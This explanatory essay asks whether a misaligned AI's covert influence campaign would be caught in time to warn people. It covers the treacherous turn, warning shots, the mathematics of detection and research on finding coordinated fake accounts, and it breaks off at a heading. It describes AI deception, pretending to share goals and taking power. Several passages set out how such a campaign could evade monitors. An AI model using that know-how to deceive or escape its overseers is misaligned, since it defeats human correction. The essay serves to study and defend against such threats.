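# Would a long-running AI influence campaign be noticed in time to serve as a warning?

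## The argument that long campaigns give early warning

An influence campaign is a planned series of acts meant to change what a group of people believes or does. Governments, companies and swindlers have all run them, often using invented people or front organisations to hide who is speaking. Many now use language models to write the material. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how advanced AI might cause serious harm, also consider the possibility that an AI system might run a covert campaign on its own behalf, to gain power that nobody meant it to have.

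Such a system would be misaligned, a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for systems that tend to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of their developers, their users or society, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. A misaligned system without factories or weapons would benefit from people willing to act for it. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, outlines a takeover of this kind on its page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*. In that scenario, the AI relies on communication, long-range planning and social engineering (tricking people into granting access or favours).

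Winning people over seems to be slow, public work, so there is some hope that an AI's campaign would be noticed early. If weaker AI systems try it first and investigators catch them, people will learn of the danger while they can still act on it. In the opposing scenario, an AI gives no sign of its intentions until it can no longer lose.

### The treacherous turn and the premature failure

The best-known version of that picture is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a series of AI accidents. Driverless lorries crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and for every system built so far they are right. Then a research group tests a far more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the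 outside world. It behaves well there, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. When the researchers let it out, it destroys them.

In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough, and begins to remake the world to suit its own goals. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the process into stages. At first the AI can do only simple tasks, on which its goals happen to agree with its makers' goals. Later it realizes that the goals differ, that people would reprogram it or switch it off if they knew, and that it can pretend to share their goals. Finally it takes control, so that nobody can correct it. Testers can learn little from good behaviour during the middle stage, because a friendly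 system and a patient hostile one would pass the same tests.

Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly, and two of his variations affect whether a long campaign would give warning. In the first, an AI indifferent to its own survival might malfunction on purpose in some interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it place more trust in its successor, which will have similar goals. A visible failure could therefore mislead the people who study it. In the second, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better. Until then there is no deception to uncover, because the AI is not pretending.

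The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to show them before it has learned to hide them, a view Baum and colleagues named the sordid stumble. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel granted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think one especially likely. He proposed experiments on AIs below human level to learn when such turns occur. In a later article, which Baum and colleagues quote, he argued that the deception would be hard to keep up because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated" and people who are smarter than the system and in charge of it would see through the lies.

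The two men disagree about the order in which abilities arrive. People will notice and fix a system that misbehaves before it has learned both what they object to and how to fake acceptable conduct, but they may not if the faking comes first. Baum and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on how hard people try to catch the AI, since a clumsy deceiver can succeed under little scrutiny and a skilled one can fail under close scrutiny.

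A stumble may be as small as a single revealing answer in a laboratory test. A premature failure is a larger event, in which an AI too weak to succeed tries to take power and fails where people can see it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks that crude systems would probably deceive in crude ways, much as children tell lies that adults easily spot. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because spotting a child's lies is poor practice for spotting those of an adult much cleverer than oneself. As systems get better at predicting the results of their actions, they should also make fewer mistakes that give them away, unless people's methods of detection improve too.

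Danaher (2015), a legal scholar, objected more fundamentally to Bostrom's reasoning. He compared it to sceptical theism, the view that humans know too little of God's possible reasons to treat apparently pointless suffering as evidence against God. The comparison has some force, because if good conduct never counts as evidence of good goals, it is hard to say what would. Similarly, the absence of known AI-run campaigns could mean that no AI has tried one or that every attempt has stayed hidden.

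### When a failure becomes a warning

A warning shot is a visible and survivable AI failure that people recognise as a sign of worse to come and act on. A failure that everyone can see may still change nothing, and then it is not a warning shot. In everyday use, the phrase suggests something on the scale of Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001, the two comparisons in *Warning shots* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Real AI. *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a stricter definition. The event must itself be a global catastrophe, and it must lower the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin by making people more worried about later catastrophes. The entry calls a lesser event that raises concern a "warning sign".

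*What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines a warning shot by its effect on a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. Exposing an influence campaign would probably not involve any deaths, so it could be at most a warning sign under the EA Forum's definition, but it could qualify as a warning shot under Kokotajlo's if enough officials and researchers changed their minds.

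Some definitions count an event as a warning shot only if people recognize it as one, so whether it qualifies depends partly on the audience. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025) that people need to understand beforehand what such a disaster would mean, or they will see it as just an accident.

### A campaign compared with a single act

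Suppose an AI system sends a single email, with a forged safety study attached, to the clerk of a parliamentary committee. If the clerk files the study without checking it, people may never have another reason to examine it.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the system's goal is for the whole parliament to drop a bill that would let inspectors shut down data centres. It invents forty people, including a retired electrician who complains about parking and a nurse who posts pictures of her dog. For two months they do little except join local groups, answer questions and get to know some two hundred real people, among them journalists, party volunteers and parliamentary staff. In the fourth month the electrician says that the inspection bill will put up power prices. Over several weeks others among the forty agree, each in different words. By the ninth month the two hundred have heard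 the point many times from people they think of as friends, a few have written to their representatives, and a petition is going round.

The forty personas each write five posts or messages a day, which adds up to 54,000 in 270 days. Each one leaves at least one trace, meaning a record that an investigator could later use, such as the post itself, a login, a payment for a phone number, or a reader's memory of the message. The electrician's life story has to stay consistent, as do the other thirty-nine, which is Goertzel's web of lies on a larger scale. Any of the two hundred may suggest meeting for coffee, which a persona can't do. Traces also last, so a journalist who unmasks one persona in the eighth month can go back to the first month and see whom it talked to.

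In one respect, the email would be easier to detect than the campaign. It contained a forgery that an expert might expose in an afternoon, whereas hardly any of the 54,000 messages need be false, or even odd. To detect the campaign, someone would have to compare many messages and notice the pattern across them.

Bostrom's takeover scenario leaves room for a campaign of this sort. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary in a reading guide to his book, describes a covert preparation phase in which the AI makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice before it acts openly. Social manipulation is one of six "superpowers" that would help it, a word Bostrom reserves for abilities well beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined. A system short of that level would have to persuade people by more ordinary means. It would have to make any friends and allies in front of outsiders, who might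 see nothing if it prepared by writing code on a hidden server instead.

### The five premises

The argument for early warning extends this last observation to a prediction that investigators will expose campaigns by weaker systems, and people will respond, before a more capable system succeeds. The argument depends on five premises all being true. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together about 33 per cent. That is the probability of a warning by this route only, and other kinds of AI failure might still provide one.

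1. Gaining real sway over people takes a long campaign. Trust usually grows through repeated contact, and a single message seldom moves a large group. But a system that people already depend on may need no campaign, because, as Carlsmith argues of useful AI in general, they will find it hard to withhold influence from something that cures diseases or wins elections for them. Experiments on how far AI-written messages change minds, and for how long, bear on this, and so do histories of how much time human campaigns have needed.

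2. Long campaigns leave more traces. With forty personas and a steady rate of posting this is simple arithmetic. The rate is the campaigner's to choose, however, and a patient system that writes every message afresh and prefers private conversation could run for years while leaving little that an outsider can compare. The relevant evidence comes from platforms' investigations of fake accounts and from tests of detection software on accounts that language models run.

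3. More traces bring earlier exposure. Each one is a further chance for somebody to notice, and a suspicious investigator can combine them. Yet traces expose nothing until someone with access to them looks, and the cases on record are by definition the ones that somebody found. Evidence on time to exposure, the period from a campaign's first act to the day an outsider identifies it, therefore has to include operations that stayed hidden for years and some allowance for those still hidden.

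4. Some systems will try before they can succeed. A system may overrate its own abilities, or expect its developers to replace it soon and decide to gamble. The chief objection is that an AI able to plan a nine-month campaign may also be able to see that it would fail, and wait, and IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, makes the case that a machine that does not age can afford such patience. Writers on AI safety forums have disputed the matter for years, partly with simple models of when rival systems would act; the conduct of present systems in tests and in ordinary use is more direct evidence.

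5. People will recognise an exposed attempt for what it is and act on it. They might instead take it for fraud, a foreign government's operation or a software fault, or recognise it correctly and do very little. Past reactions to AI failures bear on this premise, as do responses to disasters in other fields and surveys of what would change sceptics' minds.

The existing evidence on the fifth premise is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and ruin a user, but states that it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow anything worse. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that the world has met most such signs with "a collective shrug". They add that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a ban on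 research that makes viruses more dangerous, although experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (2024) cites a study in which sceptics considered a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They said such disasters would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent.

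Even people who take the warning seriously might not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race between AI developers in which a disaster costs the leader and the follower the same amount. That cost cancels out when each developer compares leading with following, so a warning that raises everyone's estimate of it leaves the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged. This result holds only if the payoffs stay the same, and a shock severe enough to make governments impose liability on developers would change them. *Warning shots* is more hopeful about governments, citing nuclear weapons as a case where they seem to have understood how destructive a weapon could be before anyone had detonated one.

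## Estimating how the chance of detection grows with a campaign's length

The premise that more traces bring earlier exposure has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that each act in a campaign has the same small chance p of exposing it, and that the acts are independent, so that a narrow escape makes the next act neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance that n acts all pass unnoticed is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one of them exposes the campaign is

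1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, the chance of detection is 0.1 per cent for a single act, about 10 per cent for 100 acts, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. The forty invented residents who opposed the inspection bill together sent 200 messages a day, so they would reach 3,000 on the fifteenth day of a nine-month campaign. Their operator would have to reduce p to about 1 in 78,000 to have an even chance of sending all 54,000 messages undetected.

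In the formula, the risk of detection depends on the number of acts rather than the number of months, so an operator that sends a tenth as many messages over the same nine months faces a much smaller risk.

### Comparing accounts with each other

Investigators can compare accounts as well as read them one at a time. Two accounts that look normal individually may log in from the same address or post the same link within seconds of each other, and software that compares accounts looks for such matches. A network of k accounts contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 accounts, 780 for the forty residents and 19,900 for 200 accounts.

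Suppose each pair of accounts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operator. If the formula counts pairs instead of acts, a network of 20 accounts has a 2 per cent chance of exposure and a network of 200 has an 86 per cent chance.

Real pairs are not independent, since one careless habit, such as renting a single server, can link every account at once, and an operator without such habits may leave no links at all. An operator can also divide 200 accounts into twenty groups of ten that share no servers, wording or targets, so that only the 900 pairs within the groups could still be linked.

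Large numbers of pairs are a problem for defenders too. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If one innocent pair in a million matched by chance, staff would have 500,000 false leads to sort through.

### Adding up weak evidence

In the first formula, each act either exposes the campaign or leaves no evidence. In a real campaign, most of the evidence would be too weak to expose it alone, but would accumulate. Statisticians handle this with a sequential test, in which they weigh each observation as it arrives and stop once the total is convincing. Abraham Wald published the best-known version in 1945.

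Suppose that ordinary members of a local group mention energy prices in 10 per cent of their posts, and that the campaign's invented residents do so in 14.5 per cent. An investigator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each post. A campaign post is 1.45 times as likely as an ordinary one to mention energy prices, so the investigator multiplies the score by 1.45 for each post that mentions them. A campaign post is 0.95 times as likely to be about something else, so the investigator multiplies the score by 0.95 for every other post. If the posts come from the campaign, the score drifts upwards by about 1 per cent a post on average. The investigator raises the alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate. By Ville's inequality, the score for an innocent group has at most a chance α of ever getting that high, however long the investigator watches.

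The average evidence per act, D, is the mean of the natural logarithm of those multipliers when the campaign is real. Statisticians call it relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in the example it is about 0.01. The number of acts needed is about

ln(1/α) / D

With α at one in a million and D at 0.01, this comes to about 1,380 acts, or what the forty residents produce in a week. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no test with the same false-alarm rate can need fewer acts on average.

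By this formula, an investigator who tolerated a false alarm in one case out of a hundred would still need about 460 acts. Lowering that rate to one in a million would take only three times as many. A platform that tests a million innocent groups needs the stricter standard, because the looser one could lead it to accuse as many as 10,000 of them.

Blending in also delays detection, however. For small deviations from normal behaviour, D varies with the square of the deviation, so an operator that halves its deviation cuts D to about a quarter and raises the number of acts needed to about 5,500. If the forty residents cut their deviation to just under a sixth, the test would on average need all nine months of their activity.

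Two further results from Agrawal and colleagues show that the investigator's task is harder than the example suggests. First, the multipliers in the example assume the investigator knows that the campaign's figure is 14.5 per cent. An investigator who has to allow for any deviation, however slight, needs somewhat more data than the formula suggests as the deviation shrinks towards zero. Second, normal behaviour varies, and the D that limits the test is the distance to the innocent explanation that fits best. Real residents who dislike a bill, for example, also post about it more than their neighbours and repeat one another's arguments. If the invented residents behaved exactly like them, D would be zero and no number of posts would be enough to detect the campaign. The proofs also assume that observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, and a conversation in a local group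 does not meet these assumptions.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, apply the idea to streams of text. They first warn about the obvious method of running a detector on every post and accusing the source as soon as one post is flagged as AI-written. If the detector is right about human writing with probability δ, the chance of falsely accusing a human after T posts is 1 − δ^T, which is the cumulative detection formula applied to false accusations. A detector that is 99 per cent accurate on human writing would wrongly accuse 63 per cent of people by their hundredth post.

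Chen and Wang's own method treats the test as a series of bets. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money. For each new post, it draws a sample of known human writing, scores both texts with an existing detector, and bets on the difference between the scores. If a person wrote the posts, the bets are fair and the money doesn't tend to grow. If a language model wrote them, the program learns which way to bet and its money tends to grow. It declares the source a machine when the money reaches 1/α. Their upper limit on the average time to detection grows at least fourfold when the gap between human and machine scores halves.

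A positive result would show only that a language model wrote the posts, and many honest people now write with one. A fast operator may also finish before a test has enough data. Chen and Wang recount how in 2019 a man named Weiss used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 of the 1,810 comments that a public website received on a medical reform waiver. It took him four days. A test that gained only 0.01 per comment would have needed 1,380 comments, more than Weiss submitted, although such a crude campaign probably yielded far more evidence per comment.

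### The square-root law

Radio engineers have worked out how much a sender can transmit without being noticed. In the standard problem, Alice wants to send a message to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens for any transmission. The channel is noisy, so after n time slots Willie has to decide whether he heard only random noise or noise plus a faint signal. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that Alice can keep his decision close to a blind guess if the number of bits she sends grows no faster than the square root of n. If the number grows faster than that, then as n increases either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can no longer read the message reliably.

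*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains the result informally. The total power of the noise over n slots varies by chance, by an amount that grows as √n. To stay hidden, Alice has to keep her total power within that variation, so her average power per slot has to shrink as 1/√n.

The formula for D leads to the same place. A weak signal of power P in noise of power N gives Willie evidence of about P²/4N² per slot, so after n slots he has n times that. If Alice wants to hold his total evidence at some small amount δ, she has to set

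P = 2N√(δ/n)

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) gives the same formula for a warden who knows everything that can physically be learned about the protocol, the timing, the noise and the calibration of the equipment.

By analogy, ordinary behaviour on a platform is the noise and a campaign's push in one direction is the signal. A campaign planned to last nine months could push three times as much in total as a one-month campaign at the same risk of detection, but only a third as much per month. An operator with no end date would have to keep slowing down, because the observer keeps the evidence from earlier months. In the original theorem, Alice avoids this by fixing n in advance and transmitting at the same low power throughout.

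The analogy partly supports both sides of the argument about early warning. Such an observer would eventually catch any campaign that kept up a steady, detectable push. But the amount a campaign can accomplish undetected still grows without limit as it gets longer, so a system that took a hundred times as long could accomplish ten times as much and remain hidden.

All of this assumes that Willie knows the normal level of noise. The 2015 overview by Bash and colleagues describes how Alice can escape the law when he has no constant baseline of noise to compare her with. She can then send at a steady rate, so the hidden total grows in proportion to n. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) adds that this rate falls towards zero as Alice requires a smaller and smaller chance of detection.

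Willie may be able to overcome this kind of ignorance. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) discusses earlier work in which he could learn the noise from periods when Alice was silent, which restored the square-root law. The paper then adds a jammer, a transmitter that has no information about Alice's plans and randomly varies its own power. Willie can no longer use quiet periods to predict the noise in the next one, so Alice can covertly transmit at a steady power even if he uses the best possible detector. Social media probably resembles both situations in part. A platform has years of records from before any given campaign, but elections, scandals and the spread of AI writing tools keep changing what its users do.

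Alice can also escape the square-root law if she is good enough at imitation. In steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent objects such as pictures, the law applies when the sender lacks a full statistical model of those objects. A sender who has one can hide an amount proportional to n, and Bash and colleagues cite later work in which a model learned from examples was enough. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, similarly prove the law for channels on which no mixture of other signals can look the same as silence. A language model is a statistical model of human writing, so a campaign that writes with one may be close to escaping the law in its wording, though its logins, timing and choice of friends could still expose it.

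The radio problem makes hiding look easier than it would be for a campaign, because Alice and Bob share a secret code that lets Bob pick her signal out of noise that means nothing to Willie. A campaign's audience has no code, so the electrician's complaint about power prices has to be plain enough for strangers to understand, and an investigator can read it too.

### When defenders cannot see the campaign

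So far p has been small but known. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the defenders cannot see this kind of campaign at all, perhaps because it leaves traces only in records that nobody checks. If they can see it, p is 0.002. The chance of exposure after n acts becomes

0.5 × (1 − 0.998^n)

This is 43 per cent after 1,000 acts and just under 50 per cent after 3,000, and it never exceeds 50 per cent however long the campaign lasts. The average of the two possible values of p is 0.001, the figure that earlier gave 63 and 95 per cent. Putting that average into the first formula therefore greatly overstates the chance of detecting a long campaign.

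Each month without detection also makes it more likely that the defenders cannot detect the campaign at all. Suppose the operator starts by giving them a 50 per cent chance of being able to. If they can, 1,000 acts have only a 13.5 per cent chance of all passing unnoticed; if they cannot, the acts are certain to pass. After 1,000 unnoticed acts, the chance that the defenders can detect the campaign has therefore fallen from 50 per cent to 12. The next 1,000 acts carry only about a 10 per cent risk of detection, compared with 43 per cent for the first 1,000. An operator whose campaign survives its early months thus has reason to expect it to survive the later ones, contrary to what one might expect from the first formula.

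The public is in a worse position than the operator because it doesn't know whether there is a campaign. We can start with equal odds on three possibilities: no campaign, a campaign that defenders could see, and one they could not. If no alarm is raised over a period in which a campaign would have carried out 1,000 acts, the probability of a visible campaign falls to about 6 per cent, and the other two rise to 47 per cent each. More silence can't make either of these more likely than the other, because silence is certain in both cases. This is a numerical version of the difficulty in Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism.

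Defenders who cannot detect a campaign at first may become able to later, because a platform buys better software, a defector brings out documents, or investigators learn a new method from an unrelated case. If such defenders had a 2 per cent chance each month of gaining this ability, about half would have it within three years, and they could then check whatever old records had survived. The 50 per cent ceiling on the chance of detection would therefore rise slowly. Whether it rose soon enough would depend on how quickly the campaign could reach its goal.

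### Grimes's model of how long conspiracies last

Values such as 0.001 and 0.002 are inventions for the sake of arithmetic. David Robert Grimes, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to estimate a comparable number from history. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) he wanted to show that certain popular conspiracy theories would require an impossible amount of discretion. His unit of risk is a person who knows the secret, and p is now the chance that one such person gives it away in a year, by accident or on purpose. For a group of constant size N, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

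1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner bracket is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes treats that chance as a yearly rate of exposure, so the total chance of exposure rises over the years.

He took his data from three American scandals: PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. In each case he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time the secret came out, and solved for p.

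| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest value, to favour the conspirators, and calculated that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, a group could have at most about 2,500 members for five years of secrecy, or 125 for a century.

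The first serious complaint was about the mathematics. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that is out can't become secret again. nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. Grimes fixed the equations in *Correction* (2016). His main conclusions still held because they were based on groups of constant size.

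The formula for constant groups still has a second oddity. Because a yearly probability cannot exceed 1, even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would need three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes kept essentially the same leak rate but counted in weeks. He calculated that a plot among 886,640 drug company employees would reach 95 per cent in 45 weeks, whereas his 2016 figure for 714,000 such employees was 3.17 years. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit, though the choice of unit hardly matters for small groups.

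The data are a bigger weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases are too few and that the group sizes are guesses. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, "from director down to janitor". If only 300 people had known, the estimate of p would be a hundred times higher. Even the published estimates differ by a factor of sixty. A group that wanted to avoid exposure for five years could have about 2,500 members under the lowest estimate, but only about 42 under the highest.

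Grimes deliberately overcounted the people involved, which lowers his estimate of each person's chance of leaking. But all three of his cases are secrets that came out, and he conceded that this might make his leak rates too high. The fullest critique, Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), argues that nobody can correct for this, because the number of conspiracies that have never come to light is unknown. Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee case. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin had become a known cure, but the deception began in 1932. Forty years of secrecy would put p at about 0.0000026, lower than the value Grimes had chosen as the most generous to conspirators.

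Hagen's other main objection is to the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein alleged that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little came of it. Snowden succeeded because he had documents. The Tuskegee researchers even published in medical journals during the study. In both cases outsiders had evidence for years before it became a scandal, so p in this model combines the chance that somebody talks with the chance that others take it seriously.

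Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, such as platforms and investigators. His formula therefore covers only leaks by insiders, which would be missing from a campaign that an AI runs by itself. At the highest of his three rates, forty human employees, each writing as one of the invented residents, would have about a 9 per cent chance of leaking over ten years. If an AI wrote for all forty and told nobody, N would be zero, and so would the chance of a human leak. Defenders might lose more than that 9 per cent chance, because Grimes had no small groups in his data and large institutions may be a poor guide to how well forty people keep a secret.

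## Finding networks of coordinated accounts

Even with no human accomplice to expose them, the forty invented residents would have to post and share links where other people could see them. Most research on detecting such campaigns looks for a behavioural signature, which is a pattern across many acts that independent people would rarely produce. An example is a group of accounts that keep swapping names with each other, though it is normal for a single account to change its name. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and sets out a general procedure that many later studies follow.

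### The standard procedure

Investigators first guess what the operator needs its accounts to do. If the aim is to promote a website, they look at shared links, and if it is to make certain posts seem popular, they look at reposts. They can also compare hashtag order, posting times or wording. They drop accounts with little activity, since two accounts that have each shared only one link may match by chance. Then they describe each remaining account by a list of numbers, such as how often it shared each link, and calculate how similar the lists are.

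Suppose four members of a local group share links to four web pages over a month. The electrician and the nurse belong to the campaign, while the teacher and the bus driver are real people.

| Account | Blog post against the bill | Report against the bill | Local newspaper | Weather forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
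| Bus driver | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for accounts that share the same links in the same proportions and 0 for accounts with no link in common. To calculate it, multiply the two accounts' counts for each page and add up the results. Then divide by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. For the electrician and the nurse this gives

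(3×2 + 2×3 + 1×0 + 0×1) / (√14 × √14) = 12/14 = 0.86

The teacher and the bus driver score 0.96, so the two real people look more alike than the two fake ones. They both read the local paper and check the weather, as half the town does. Researchers correct for this by giving rare items more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. If 500 of the town's 1,000 accounts shared each popular page and five shared each page about the bill, the weights are 1.10 for the popular pages and 5.30 for the pages about the bill.

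| Pair | Similarity from plain counts | Similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician and nurse | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Teacher and bus driver | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Electrician and teacher | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Nurse and teacher | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Electrician and bus driver | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Nurse and bus driver | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Investigators now keep only the strongest links. A cut-off of 0.8 leaves only the link between the electrician and the nurse. A cut-off of 0.65 would also connect the teacher to the electrician, even though the teacher shared only one blog post. In three of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5 or 1 per cent of links. Finally, investigators pick out the groups of accounts that are still connected and read their posts, because they can't tell from the similarity score why accounts behave alike.

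### Early tests on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five sets of Twitter data. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, they found three clusters, totaling 315 accounts, that kept posting the same pictures, some for the protesters and some against. In another set, they looked for accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies during the same half-hour periods, and many of the clusters were ordinary spam. They had no list of known campaign accounts to compare their results with, so they could estimate how many of the flagged accounts were really coordinated by checking clusters by hand, but they couldn't estimate how many coordinated accounts they had missed.

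By then, Twitter had begun publishing archives of accounts it attributed to state-backed operations. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from these archives and from ordinary users who posted the same hashtags in the same periods. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

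With the settings that earlier studies had used, single behaviours scored between 0.47 and 0.61. Better settings raised this to between 0.52 and 0.72. The largest gain came from merging the networks for five behaviours into one, which scored 0.83 on average. Accounts within an operation often do different jobs, so each behaviour reveals only some of them. The network based on shared links, for example, contained 94 per cent of the Russian accounts but only 44 per cent of the Cuban ones. Looking for accounts with some similarity to many others, instead of a very strong similarity to one, also helped.

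Luceri and colleagues then trained software on labelled examples from all the operations together. Of the accounts it flagged, 95% belonged to a campaign (precision), and it found 70% of the campaign accounts (recall).

These are good results, but they measure how well outsiders can recognise accounts that Twitter had already caught. Luceri and colleagues point out that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly how it identified them. If Twitter tended to catch accounts that copied each other, software that looks for copying will do well on its archives, and accounts from campaigns that Twitter missed may be among the ordinary users.

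*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reported that a detector's accuracy fell on campaigns unlike those in its training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured the drop in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* using F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Their detectors averaged between 0.84 and 0.92 when trained and tested on the same state's accounts, but between 0.52 and 0.55 when tested on another state's. No operator in these archives was trying to evade those particular detectors. An AI's first campaign would be new to everyone, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how such software would perform on it.

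### What newer studies add

Silva and colleagues replace the toy example's arbitrary cut-off with a test of how surprising each similarity is. They simulate accounts that are as active as the real ones but pick links or hashtags at random, with popular items picked more often. Then they count how often the simulated accounts produce a similarity as high as the real one.

The more active two accounts are, the more similar they tend to look by chance. Two accounts that each used ten hashtags typically reach a similarity of about 0.2 by chance, while two that each used 500 typically exceed 0.9. In data on a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues compared two pairs of accounts with nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce such a match less than 1 per cent of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the busier pair.

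The best version combined evidence from reposts, hashtags and links. Its AUC averaged about 0.75 over nine operations, but results varied widely. The method ranked the accounts of a Venezuelan operation almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.0. On one Iranian operation it scored 0.34, which is worse than guessing, because ordinary users looked more suspicious than the campaign's accounts.

Even these scores leave out the quietest accounts, because the method considers only accounts with at least ten relevant posts. It also considers only links or hashtags that at least ten accounts used. In another Iranian operation, 227 of 2,519 campaign accounts met these conditions. An operator could keep its links out of the analysis by dividing its accounts into groups of nine, each with its own links, if nobody else shared them.

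Operators can also make coordinated accounts harder to find by spreading their reposts out over time. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) linked accounts that reposted the same tweet within a time limit, and tested limits from ten seconds to a day. In some of the 14 campaigns they studied, the shortest limits were enough to reveal groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts. In two others, one Armenian and one Venezuelan, such groups hardly ever appeared until the researchers allowed more time. But longer limits also linked more genuine users, since many people repost a popular tweet within a day.

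*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studies the habits of individual accounts instead of comparing accounts with each other. Its data cover 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts. The software recorded only what users did, such as starting a thread, replying or waiting, and not what they wrote. The best version had an F1 score of 94.9 per cent, averaged over the two kinds of user. With just the first three actions, that version scored 88.9 per cent and a simpler one 91.4 per cent, partly because the Russian accounts tended to start several threads straight away while most newcomers began by replying.

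A campaign detected after three actions would have very little time to operate. However, the software was trained on other accounts in the same Russian operation, and an operator that knew about the habit could have its accounts reply first.

### Genuine movements also coordinate

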